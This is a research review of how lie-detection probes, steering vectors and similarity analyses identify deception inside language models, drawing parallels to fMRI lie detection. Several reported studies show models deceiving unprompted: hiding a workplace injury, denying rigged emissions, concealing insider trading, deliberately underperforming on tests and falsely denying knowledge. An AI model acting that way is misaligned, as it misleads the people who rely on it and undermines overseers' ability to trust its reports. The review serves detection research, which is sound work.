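They tested only a few conversations, and people disagree about the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations). The chakras script is better evidence because its questions have clearer answers. Model size may also matter, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little.

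The conversation sometimes changed the effects of steering too. Before the chakras conversation, one direction pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes" to questions on that topic, and afterwards the same direction pushed it towards "No". With the consciousness conversation, the direction had similar effects before and after.

A model may still have a stable record of the truth when a probe's answer reverses under role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight existing probes on personas that hold false beliefs, and many failed to flag the personas' false statements. But the paper also presents a new probe that separates true from false statements during role-play, so the failures may come partly from how researchers trained the earlier probes.

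Role-play also makes it harder to say what counts as a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a statement as false if it contradicts what the model believes in its default role as an assistant, even if it agrees with the persona. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a model could deceive someone by switching to an ignorant persona, although the persona would never be lying. Personas differ in style as well as honesty, and the paper lists style among the things lie detectors have picked up by mistake.

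### Does any added text turn the direction?

Honest and lying prompts contain different words, so researchers need to know how much a truth direction changes when the added text has nothing to do with lying. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested truth probes on statements that followed other sentences. The probes responded to sentences that supported or contradicted the statement, as they should, but often also to sentences that had no bearing on its truth.

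Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tracked the effect of background text across the layers of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to write for or against a statement, with or without a background passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. They then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

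In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, began to fall around layer 9, and reached its minimum near layer 15. It usually stayed about the same after that, but in Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-4B it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages about other statements. In Llama's last layer, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge didn't turn it significantly more than irrelevant text did.

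These angles turn out not to depend on truth at all. If a statement is true, the true completion is the one that supports it, and if it is false, the true completion is the one that argues against it. For any one statement, then, the "truth vector" is

**v** = *s* (**a**₊ − **a**₋)

where **a**₊ is the activation before a supporting completion, **a**₋ is the activation before an opposing one, and *s* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The sign *s* is the same with and without the passage, so it cancels when one calculates the angle. Replacing the truth labels with coin flips would leave every angle unchanged.

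The experiment measures how background text changes the vector that represents an instruction to argue for or against something. Even irrelevant text turned this vector, and a conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge turned it further. An instruction to lie creates a similar conflict, because it calls for an answer that contradicts what the model knows. Some of the angle between the truth directions under honest and lying instructions may therefore come from added text or conflict in general. A turn well past 90 degrees is harder to explain this way, since unrelated changes usually push a cosine only towards zero.

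### Selfishness and effort in the brain scanner

Brain researchers have long had the same problem. The review *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* explains that many studies assume lying takes more effort than telling the truth, and that this effort increases blood flow in particular brain regions. But most regions take part in many mental processes, so activity in one of them doesn't show that someone is lying.

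Brain activity can also track the intention to deceive more closely than whether a statement is false. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (Volz, Vogeley and colleagues, 2015), participants played a game in which they told another player which of two options would pay that player more. Some told the truth but expected the other player not to believe it. Volz and colleagues call this sophisticated deception, and it activated much of the same network as plain lying, including a region that helps people think about what others believe.

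The classification relies on what the sender expected, so it may include people who told the truth without intending to deceive but doubted that anyone would believe them. Still, the result shows that comparing false statements with true ones, as most studies of language models do, can miss deception.

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate deception from selfishness. They scanned 33 people who played two games with the same payoffs. In each round, one option paid the sender more and the other paid the receiver more, and only the sender could see the amounts. In the deception game, the sender chose between true and false messages such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, the messages had the form "I prefer that you choose option A", so a sender could be selfish without lying.

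Lee and colleagues trained a predictor on brain activity in the deception game and tested it on people left out of training. It distinguished their average activity during lies from their average activity during true messages 78.8% of the time, but it also distinguished selfish from generous choices in the control game 69.7% of the time. The difference amounts to only three of the 33 people and was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent signal for lying evidently reflected something that selfish choices share with lies.

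Lee and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the confound. They removed the brain regions that best predicted selfishness, relabelled all the choices in the control game as truthful, and subtracted the variation in behaviour that the two games shared. Each method reduced the confound only by making the predictor worse at detecting lies.

Their fourth method, dual-goal tuning, changes the predictor itself. Let **b** be its weights, and let **c** be the pattern of covariance between brain activity and selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

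**b** − *λ* (**c** · **b** / **c** · **c**) **c**

This subtracts some of the part of **b** that lies along **c**. The number *λ* sets how much to subtract, and Lee and colleagues chose it so that the predictor would perform at chance in the control game. The results for individual choices were:

| Test | Original predictor | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lies against true messages (AUC) | 56.6% | 56.0% |
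| Correlation with selfish choices in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| Lies against selfish choices that were not lies (AUC) | No better than chance | 53.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of the confound with little loss in performance. The last result is the most important, because it shows directly that the corrected predictor could tell a lie from a choice that was only selfish. But the predictor beat the 50% expected by chance only by a tiny margin, far too small for a practical lie detector.

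After the correction, activity in the left occipital pole, a visual area, no longer predicted lies, while activity in the superior frontal gyrus still did. A similar correction could have as large an effect on which layers of a language model predict lies.

Researchers could apply the method to language models with far less noise, using the puzzle about Alice and Bob as the control game. They would train a probe to separate lying from honest runs, then subtract whatever also separates Bob's questions from Alice's. But if lying does use a general reversal, the subtraction would remove part of the mechanism of lying along with the confound. Anything left over would be specific to lying only relative to that puzzle. Lee and colleagues similarly caution that the remaining signal in their own result might come from judging whether a message is true, which only the deception game required.

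## Does the split appear when the model lies without being told to?

When a prompt tells a model to lie, the instruction is in the text before the model starts to answer. Without that instruction, the prompt may contain only a reason to lie, such as a commission or a fine, and similar prompts may lead to honest answers in some cases and false ones in others. Whether the model lies could be determined while it reads the prompt, as it generates its first word, or halfway through a long answer.

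A layer-by-layer comparison of honest answers and instructed lies picks up both how the model processes the instruction and how it produces a false answer about a fact it knows. Only the second might also occur in an uninstructed lie. Training a model with rewards to deceive a rival removes the instruction, but the prompt still identifies the listener as a rival.

### A guard failure in a factory

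*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lying with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt states a fact that the user then asks about. The instructed prompts add an order such as "Answer questions deceptively using fabrication." The uninstructed prompts add a temptation to lie. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

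Another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, classified each uninstructed reply by whether it was honest, fabricated something or left something out. For the instructed replies, the instruction served as the label.

In each setting, Luikham calculated a deception direction by subtracting the average activation for honest replies from the average for deceptive ones. At layer 35 of 80, over the tokens of the reply, the cosine similarity between the two settings' directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, it was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

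Luikham's chance level of 0.011 is the typical cosine between random directions in 8,192 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so unrelated labels can produce much larger cosines, as the shuffled labels did in the comparison of lying with sycophancy. A cosine of 0.5 probably still reflects something shared, but it may not be an intention to deceive. Once the model has written that there was no injury, its reply contradicts the system prompt in both settings, and the direction may represent that contradiction. At the last prompt token, before the model has written anything false, the overlap almost disappears.

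Luikham also trained probes in each setting. The table gives results at layer 35, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed replies | Instructed replies | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed replies | Uninstructed replies | 0.934 | 0.981 |
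| Instructed lying, last prompt token | Uninstructed replies | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed lying, last prompt token | Uninstructed lying, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on uninstructed lies transferred better than probes trained on instructed ones, partly because uninstructed lies are harder for any probe to detect. The two transfers kept 98% and 96% of the accuracy of a probe trained in the test setting. However, the 0.893 comes from the combination of token positions that worked best for the instructed probe.

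The asymmetry is much clearer for classifiers that distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. A classifier trained on uninstructed replies correctly identified at least 92% of each class in the instructed setting. One trained on instructed replies identified only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions in the uninstructed setting.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to where the split arises. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined whether the reply would be deceptive, but a linear probe at the end of the prompt could hardly predict this. The difference may arise only as the model writes the reply, or the information may be at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

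These results do not show at which layer the split begins, because probes trained and tested on uninstructed replies already scored 0.918 at layer 20, the earliest layer tested. The probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.500 on uninstructed replies at layers 20 and 25, then rose to 0.873 by layer 35. This rise does not necessarily mean that the two kinds of lying converge in the later layers. A balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 usually means that a probe has put every reply in the same class, so a shifted threshold could explain the low scores.

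### Steering with an order the model never received

The best steering vectors came from the last prompt token, where the uninstructed probe had failed. Luikham added them at layers 19 to 32 and had the judge score the replies for deception from 0 to 100. Each pair of scores below gives the result of steering away from deception, then towards it. On instructed prompts, Luikham steered away from deception when the model was told to lie and towards it when the model was told to be honest.

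| Prompts | Kind of lie | Unsteered | Instructed vector | Uninstructed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Uninstructed | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 92.8 if told to lie, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed | Omission | 80.2 if told to lie, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

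The instructed vector had the larger effect in six of the eight comparisons. The uninstructed vector did slightly better at changing omissions on uninstructed prompts.

This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it seems. The instructed vector at the last prompt token is the difference between having been told to lie and having been told to be honest. Adding it may work much like giving the instruction, and an instruction to be honest could well prevent uninstructed lies, whatever mechanism produces them.

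The uninstructed vector's success is more surprising because the probe did so badly at the same token. Averaging over many prompts can reveal a small, consistent difference that doesn't show in any single prompt. Luikham also rescaled the vectors before adding them, which would magnify such a difference.

These results all come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote. The judge agreed with a human rater about fabrication in 85% of 120 replies and about omission in 82%.

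### The Volkswagen salesman

Yang and colleagues also tested their analysis of paths through the layers on role-play. In one scenario, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman whose job is to do whatever it can to make the sale. A customer asks whether the rigged emissions test was an accident, and the model says it was. The truth directions in the role-play and honest conditions again rotated away from each other over the layers, as they must when the yes-or-no answers are reversed.

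The more informative test used the three-way classifier of whole paths, with truthful answers in role-play replacing failed lies. When trained and tested in the same setting, the classifier was right 90% of the time for instructed lying and 82% for role-play. Its accuracy was 68% when trained on instructed lying and tested on role-play, and 76% when trained on role-play and tested on instructed lying.

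As before, recognizing the honest prompts and guessing on the rest would score about 67%, so the 68% is barely evidence that the paths of instructed lies resemble those of role-played ones. The 76% is better, since under the same assumptions it means correctly telling lies from truthful answers on about 64% of the remaining prompts, where chance is 50%.

As in Luikham's results, training on the uninstructed setting gave the higher transfer score. But each transfer kept about the same share of the accuracy possible in its test setting (83% for role-play and 84% for instructed lying), so instructed lies may simply be easier to recognize.

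### Probes that learn the instruction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe using instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on lies that nobody had requested. The training data pair each factual statement with two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The experimenter fills in the statement as the model's reply, and the probe learns to use the activations over that reply to identify which prompt came before it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes and builds on this method.

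*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses a version of the probe that is not given the last five tokens. It might receive "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The text is identical in both conditions, so the probe can learn only how the prompt has changed the activations. Even so, the original probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests.

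This is the best evidence that a trace of instructed deception also appears in uninstructed lies. But such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play too, so they may partly detect that the model is playing a part or making something up rather than deceiving.

The result also depends heavily on the model and prompts. With the original prompt pair, a probe on Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. The choice of prompt pair explained most of the variation among the study's probes, while layer explained only 2.7%. But the study compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the low figure doesn't show that depth hardly matters.

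On ten datasets of lies, the original prompt pair gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Other pairs target particular types of deception, and choosing the best of these for each dataset gave 0.797. That last figure is too high because the choice used the test data. Still, the choices were not just luck, since the pair that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

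In nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Probes can therefore detect the lies in these nine datasets almost perfectly when trained on examples from the same dataset, although they may rely on quirks of that dataset.

A probe for instructions can fail, as in one example where the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company "even if it requires omitting or downplaying certain information". This comes close to an instruction to deceive, so instructed and uninstructed lying are not always easy to separate. The model truthfully confirmed that Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the original probe flagged the reply as deceptive. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. The paper suggests that the original probe may respond when the model tells the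 truth in a role that calls for a lie. That could explain its AUC of 0.374 on a benchmark set full of such roles, since a probe that responded only to the role should have scored near 0.5.

### The best layer changes with the lie

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) applies probes trained on instructions to Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that four open-weight models produced themselves. The AUCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers:

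| What the model lies about | Does the prompt encourage lying? | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | Yes | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Facts, in varied deception tasks | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Yes | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| The right choice on a hazardous question | No | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | No | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe works whenever the prompt encourages lying and does worse than chance when it doesn't. We would expect this if the probe had learned how the model represents encouragement to deceive. At layer 40, the probe detects both kinds of unencouraged lie better than chance, but its scores for insider trading are reversed. An experimenter would therefore choose layer 20 after testing only insider trading, but layer 40 after testing only denials of hazardous knowledge.

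The pattern does not hold across models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Going deeper raised the AUC of an ordinary linear probe on the persuasion game from 0.76 to 0.84, but lowered it on hazardous choices from 0.64 to 0.31. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe usually ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers at both depths, with AUCs of 0.14 and 0.13. The training data also differed, so the model alone may not explain the difference from Llama.

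The information was still recoverable. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on some of the denials and asked the model a follow-up question before reading its activations, the probe scored 0.94 and 0.95 at the two depths.

### Two meanings of "I do not know the answer"

When a model claims not to know an answer, a lie and an honest reply can be the same sentence, which allows an unusually strict test. On Liars' Bench, Llama answered "I do not know the answer" 78 times when it did know and 112 times when it did not. The wording of the reply cannot explain any difference between the two groups.

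*The Geometry of Lies* tests two kinds of direction on these replies. A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and when it plays honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The knowledge direction is the difference between its average activations on 60 questions it can certainly answer and on 60 that nobody can answer. The experimenters filled in the same denials after every question.

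The persona directions mainly followed the wording. One of them, built from characters who feign ignorance, flagged 88% of the lying denials but also 95% of the honest ones, and none of the honest claims to know. The table gives AUCs when the wording is controlled, together with the 97.5th percentile for 1,000 random directions:

| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, 97.5th percentile |
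|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beats random directions in Llama and Mistral but only narrowly in Qwen. The Gemma test is weak evidence because it had just 34 lies and controlled only the opening sentence. Some random directions do surprisingly well because the lies and honest denials are responses to different questions, and the questions themselves affect the activations.

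Even a perfect knowledge direction would detect only that the model knows the answer, which is also true when the model honestly admits it, so it could not locate a decision to lie. It corresponds to the information about the fact in the true-or-false experiments. The persona directions were meant to supply the deceptive part, but in Llama and Qwen none of the main ones beat the random range once the wording was fixed.

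In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. A probe separated the lying denials from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.995. On its own, this pair is weak evidence, because fine-tuning gives each model its own pattern of activations. Almost any direction might separate the two patterns, and half the time it would happen to score the lying model as the more deceptive one.

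### Forty sentences before the lie

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so honest and deceptive processing may diverge at some point in the text as well as at some layer. Merrill and Srivastava looked for the sentence at which four such models become likely to deceive. In one of their scenarios, an investment adviser earns the highest commission on the product with the lowest expected return and the highest risk. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive. The details of the scenario determine whether a recommendation counts as deceptive, so the study needed no judge.

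Merrill and Srivastava cut off a deliberation after a given sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and count the deceptive endings. They repeat this after other sentences to track how the probability of deception changes. They call a rise of more than 30 percentage points at a single sentence a commitment juncture. With 50 samples before and 50 after the sentence, the standard error of the difference is at most 10 points, so sampling noise would rarely produce such a jump.

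When a deliberation contained a jump, the first one came on average 57% to 67% of the way through, depending on the model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose deliberations averaged about 70 sentences, this is around sentence 40. In a test on 100 examples, a majority of human readers predicted deception 26% of the time when the text stopped just before the jump, and 79% of the time when it included the jump.

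Many lies had no such moment. Only 16% of the deceptive deliberations in GPT-OSS-20B contained a jump, and 58% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The selection of scenarios also favours late jumps, because Merrill and Srivastava kept only those in which the model lied some of the time. This excluded scenarios that always produced a lie, where the outcome was settled before the first sentence.

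Classifiers could detect the jumps modestly well from the models' internals. When trained on four kinds of scenario and tested on a fifth, they reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 using final-layer activations, and did about as well using changes in attention. Classifiers that used only the words reached at most 0.54. These results do not show at which layer the change begins, because the activations came from the final layer and the attention measures pooled all layers.

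One of the five scenarios also counts advice as deceptive whenever it departs from the shortest path through a maze, so the deceptive examples include simple mistakes.

Reasoning models make it much harder to choose the token at which to search the layers for a split. Most true-or-false experiments record activations just before a one-word answer. In a reasoning model, a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss a split that appears 40 sentences later, while a measurement just before the final answer would find a decision the model had already written down. Luikham's probe performed near chance at the end of the prompt, which is consistent with a late decision, although the model tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model.

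### Are lies less stable than honest answers?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests six open-weight models on dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option, so the test measures what the model advises, not whether it lies itself.

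The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and deliberating first made them more honest. Rephrasing the dilemmas, sampling new answers and adding random noise to the activations each reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that it occupies small regions of the activation space that a slight disturbance can move the model out of.

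The same asymmetry would appear for any uncommon answer. If a model gave the honest answer to every dilemma with 80% probability, independently each time, resampling would reverse 80% of the deceptive answers and only 20% of the honest ones, even with no difference in geometry. Real dilemmas vary, which makes the effect smaller but would not eliminate it.

A more direct test avoids part of this problem. Yuan and colleagues took the final-layer activations just before two answers of the same kind, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the model still gave that answer. In Gemma-3-12B, 31 of the 192 paths between deceptive answers failed this check at some point, and none of the 192 paths between honest answers did. In Qwen3-4B, no path failed until noise was added. Then 28 deceptive and 20 honest paths failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence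 for smaller deceptive regions therefore comes mainly from Gemma.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the written reasoning can't fully explain the model's choice. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to read Gemma's deliberations, cut off before any stated decision, and predict the recommendation. Gemini was right for 97% of the honest deliberations and 53% of the deceptive ones, and they describe the latter as chance. But it predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest deliberations, so on this balanced sample its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. Roughly half of the deceptive recommendations were therefore predictable from the text before Gemma stated them.

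Luikham's control for steering suggests that fabrications seem unstable at least partly because they are rare. Among the uninstructed scenarios that had produced fabrications, the instructed vector made 97% of replies honest and the uninstructed vector 86%, but random vectors of the same strength also made 35% honest. Across all the scenarios, however, random steering left the average fabrication score between 4.1 and 10.5, compared with 6.2 without steering, so it probably created new fabrications about as often as it removed old ones. Honest replies were far more common, so the same number of reversals was a much smaller share of them.

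## What experiment could tell the explanations apart?

In a true-or-false task, the instruction, the truth of the statement and the prescribed answer are linked, so that any two determine the third. Using more statements or a better probe won't remove this link. A different task can weaken it, and brain researchers have worked out how to separate the signals in tasks where it remains.

### Changing the task

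Random letter codes, such as those in Jayabahu's game, separate the answer from the token that expresses it. They leave the link itself intact, because the model still has only two possible answers.

A question with four possible answers weakens the link between the model's answer and the right one. Suppose a model must lie about the capital of Australia, and the prompt lists Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in random order. If the model is about to choose the second option, the right one could be the first, third or fourth. Someone who knew only the instruction and the model's upcoming answer could guess the right option a third of the time. A probe that identified it in 90% of lying runs would have to be using other information. Four options also separate negating the truth from choosing a replacement, since "not Canberra" doesn't determine which city to name.

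In a failed lie, the model is told to lie but answers truthfully, which helps separate the effect of the instruction from that of the answer. Yang and colleagues traced paths along the direction from false to true statements, and the paths of failed lies matched neither those of successful lies nor those of honest answers. But failed lies are not a random sample of attempted lies, and may come mostly from weak prompts or from facts the model knows especially well. A fair comparison would match each failed lie with a successful one about the same statement, under a similarly worded prompt.

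The puzzle about Alice and Bob separates reversing an answer from saying something false. It has the same structure as the lying task. The viewpoint in the question replaces the instruction, the stated side replaces the truth, and the answer is "left" or "right". Researchers can therefore run every analysis below on both tasks.

### Three distances, three signals

Even in a true-or-false task, where the labels can't separate the explanations, the geometry of the activations can. Averaging the activations at one layer for each of the four combinations of instruction and truth gives four averages, which form six pairs. The two averages in each pair have exactly one property in common. For example, the honest average for true statements and the lying average for false ones share only the prescribed answer, "True".

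Square the distance within each pair, then average over the two pairs of each type:

- D1: same instruction, different truth
- D2: different instruction, same truth
- D3: different instruction and different truth, so the same prescribed answer

As before, **u**, **v** and **w** stand for the parts of the average activation that reflect the instruction, the truth and the coming answer. The squared distance between true and false statements is 4|**v**|² + 4|**w**|² + 8**v**·**w** in the honest condition. In the lying condition, the last term has a minus sign, so it cancels in the average. The cross terms in the other two distances cancel in the same way, which leaves

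D1 = 4|**v**|² + 4|**w**|²

D2 = 4|**u**|² + 4|**w**|²

D3 = 4|**u**|² + 4|**v**|²

Each part contributes to two of the distances, so adding those two and subtracting the remaining one isolates it:

context = (D2 + D3 − D1) / 2 = 4|**u**|²

truth = (D1 + D3 − D2) / 2 = 4|**v**|²

answer = (D1 + D2 − D3) / 2 = 4|**w**|²

Here are two layers with invented distances:

| Layer | D1 | D2 | D3 | Context | Truth | Answer |
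|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Later | 9 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

At the earlier layer, the closest averages are those with the same truth, and there is no answer signal. At the later layer, the closest are those with the same prescribed answer. If **v** and **w** are perpendicular, the cosine between the honest and lying truth directions goes from 1 to −0.78, an angle of 141 degrees. Unlike the cosine, the decomposition also shows that the truth signal shrank from 4 to 1. (With real activations, one would first divide the distances by the typical spread at that layer.)

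This arithmetic isn't evidence about any model, but brain researchers have applied the same idea to real data. Allefeld and Haynes (2014), in *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA*, analysed scans of people looking at objects from four categories, shown to the left or right of a central dot. Their method measures the effects of position and category, and also their interaction, which is how much the category patterns change with position. In the lying experiment, the instruction and the truth are the two main effects, and the answer is their interaction.

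Allefeld and Haynes also subtract the interaction from the main effect to find where category patterns stay stable across positions. The equivalent for lying is truth minus answer, which simplifies to D3 − D2. Where this difference is positive, a truth classifier trained on honest runs should transfer to lies, and where it is negative, the classifier's output should reverse. The method could first be tested on the attention heads that Campbell and colleagues probed in Llama-2-70b-chat. For many of them, D3 − D2 should be positive before about layer 23 and negative afterwards.

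A large signal is not necessarily important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that RSA can misrepresent how similar two networks' computations are when some features account for much more variance than others. The answer signal might be eight times as large as the truth signal even if later layers depend on both.

### A distance that can come out as zero

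An ordinary squared distance can't be negative, so random errors tend to increase it. Suppose they add 2 to each distance at the earlier layer, giving 6, 3 and 7. The answer signal then becomes 1 instead of 0. A researcher looking for the first layer with any answer signal would pick a layer at the start of the model.

Using the same statements under both instructions changes which signal the error affects. The statements' quirks largely cancel in D2, which compares a set of statements with itself, but not in D1 or D3. With distances of 6, 1 and 7, the answer signal is correctly 0, but the truth signal is 6 instead of 4. True and false statements might therefore seem to separate in the first few layers just because they mention different cities.

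Cross-validated distances remove this bias. Split the statements into halves A and B, find the difference between two conditions separately in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences:

*d*² = (**x**_A − **y**_A) · (**x**_B − **y**_B)

The product tends to be positive if the conditions really differ, because both halves then contain the same difference. Otherwise, each half contains only its own errors, which are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one. For example, errors of (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4) give a product of −0.11. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, explain that when the true distance is zero, the estimates are distributed symmetrically around zero. A negative squared distance is therefore an ordinary result, and zero is a meaningful baseline.

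Caplette and Lippé also propose a variant that includes distances within each half. It was slightly more reliable on brain recordings and more accurate in simulations. But it assumes that errors in the two conditions are unrelated, which is false when both conditions use the same statements. The plain formula is safer for a lying experiment, as long as every version of a statement goes into the same half.

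The two halves should also use different wordings of both instructions, so that the context signal includes only what the wordings have in common. With a single honest prompt, like the one Yang and colleagues used, any quirk of its wording would appear in both halves, and cross-validation could not remove it.

### Rival matrices in a study of false beliefs

Researchers can also turn each explanation into a dissimilarity matrix and see which one best matches the measured distances. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) calls this hypothesis-driven RSA. For lying, the instruction matrix would contain a 0 for every pair of runs with the same instruction and a 1 for every other pair. The truth and answer matrices would follow the same rule. Researchers would then fit the measured squared distances as a weighted sum of the three matrices,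 plus a constant for the scatter among individual runs. The weights are the context, truth and answer signals. Researchers can add matrices for rival explanations, such as the topic or the letter about to appear.

A good example of such an experiment is *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026), which studies how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles false beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later moves it to Juniper Lane. If Alice misses the move, she will look for it on Elm Avenue. Some attention heads respond to whether her belief differs from reality, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer.

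The stories had a confound similar to the one in lying experiments. An outdated belief always pointed to the first location in the text, so the matrices for divergence and answer position correlated at 0.996 or higher, and no statistical test could have separated them. The researchers therefore switched to short Python programs in which a list *b* is either a copy of list *a* or another name for it (an alias). After *a* changes, a copy keeps the old value and an alias shows the new one. They used 144 programs and varied the position of the queried item independently of whether *b* was a copy.

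They then compared the heads' outputs with the rival matrices. The table gives rank correlations, with the range for three measures of position:

| Heads and how they were chosen | Copy or alias | Position | Answer | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 heads that respond to divergence, from code | 0.851 | 0.095–0.209 | 0.059 | 0.99 |
| 14 heads that retrieve answers, from code | 0.373 | 0.030–0.155 | 0.461 | 0.63 |
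| 22 heads that retrieve answers, from stories | 0.613 | 0.064–0.233 | 0.448 | 0.85 |

The noise ceilings come from repeating each combination of features in two different programs. Given these ceilings, 0.461 is a better fit than it looks because the structure in those heads' outputs is less repeatable.

In the last row, heads that retrieve answers match the copy-or-alias matrix better than the answer matrix. This doesn't necessarily contradict the account, because the two matrices have different maximum scores. The rank correlation between a matrix of 0s and 1s and a set of untied distances can't exceed √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of 1s. About half the pairs of programs differ in copy or alias, which gives a maximum of 0.87, so 0.851 is close to the highest possible score. If nine pairs in ten had different answers, the maximum for the answer matrix would be only 0.52. Sahin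 and colleagues also caution that these raw correlations don't show which feature the heads encode more strongly. The three matrices for lying would avoid this problem, because each has about equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

Sahin and colleagues tested each correlation against 1,000 random shuffles of the programs. They corrected for multiple comparisons when choosing heads but not when comparing matrices. All but one of the results in this experiment had *p* = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles, and would remain significant after a correction for 20 tests. The other result had *p* = 0.034 and would no longer be significant after that correction.

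Even this design did not rule out token position as an explanation. A second experiment distinguished a change to the whole list from a change to the queried item. In it, the divergence heads from code matched token position (0.405) better than whole-list divergence (0.294), so the researchers built pairs of programs with the answer at the same position and patched the heads between them. The patches still shifted the model towards the other answer, with estimated effects 89% to 99% as large as when positions were not matched. The heads can therefore affect the answer without a difference in position, which the similarity analysis could not have shown.

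### Has anyone tried this on lying?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used RSA to compare honest and lying runs of a language model, but several have come close since *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* proposed a layer-by-layer comparison.

Long and colleagues pooled true and false statements when they measured distances, so their results mostly reflect **u**. Ye and colleagues used RSA on corrupted reasoning, not on deception. Yuan and colleagues compared pairs of reasoning texts within each category. In Olmo 3 7B, the average similarity was 0.96 for honest pairs and 0.87 for deceptive ones, but in Gemma 3 4B it was 0.95 and 0.94. These averages measure how spread out each category is, but not how its members are arranged.

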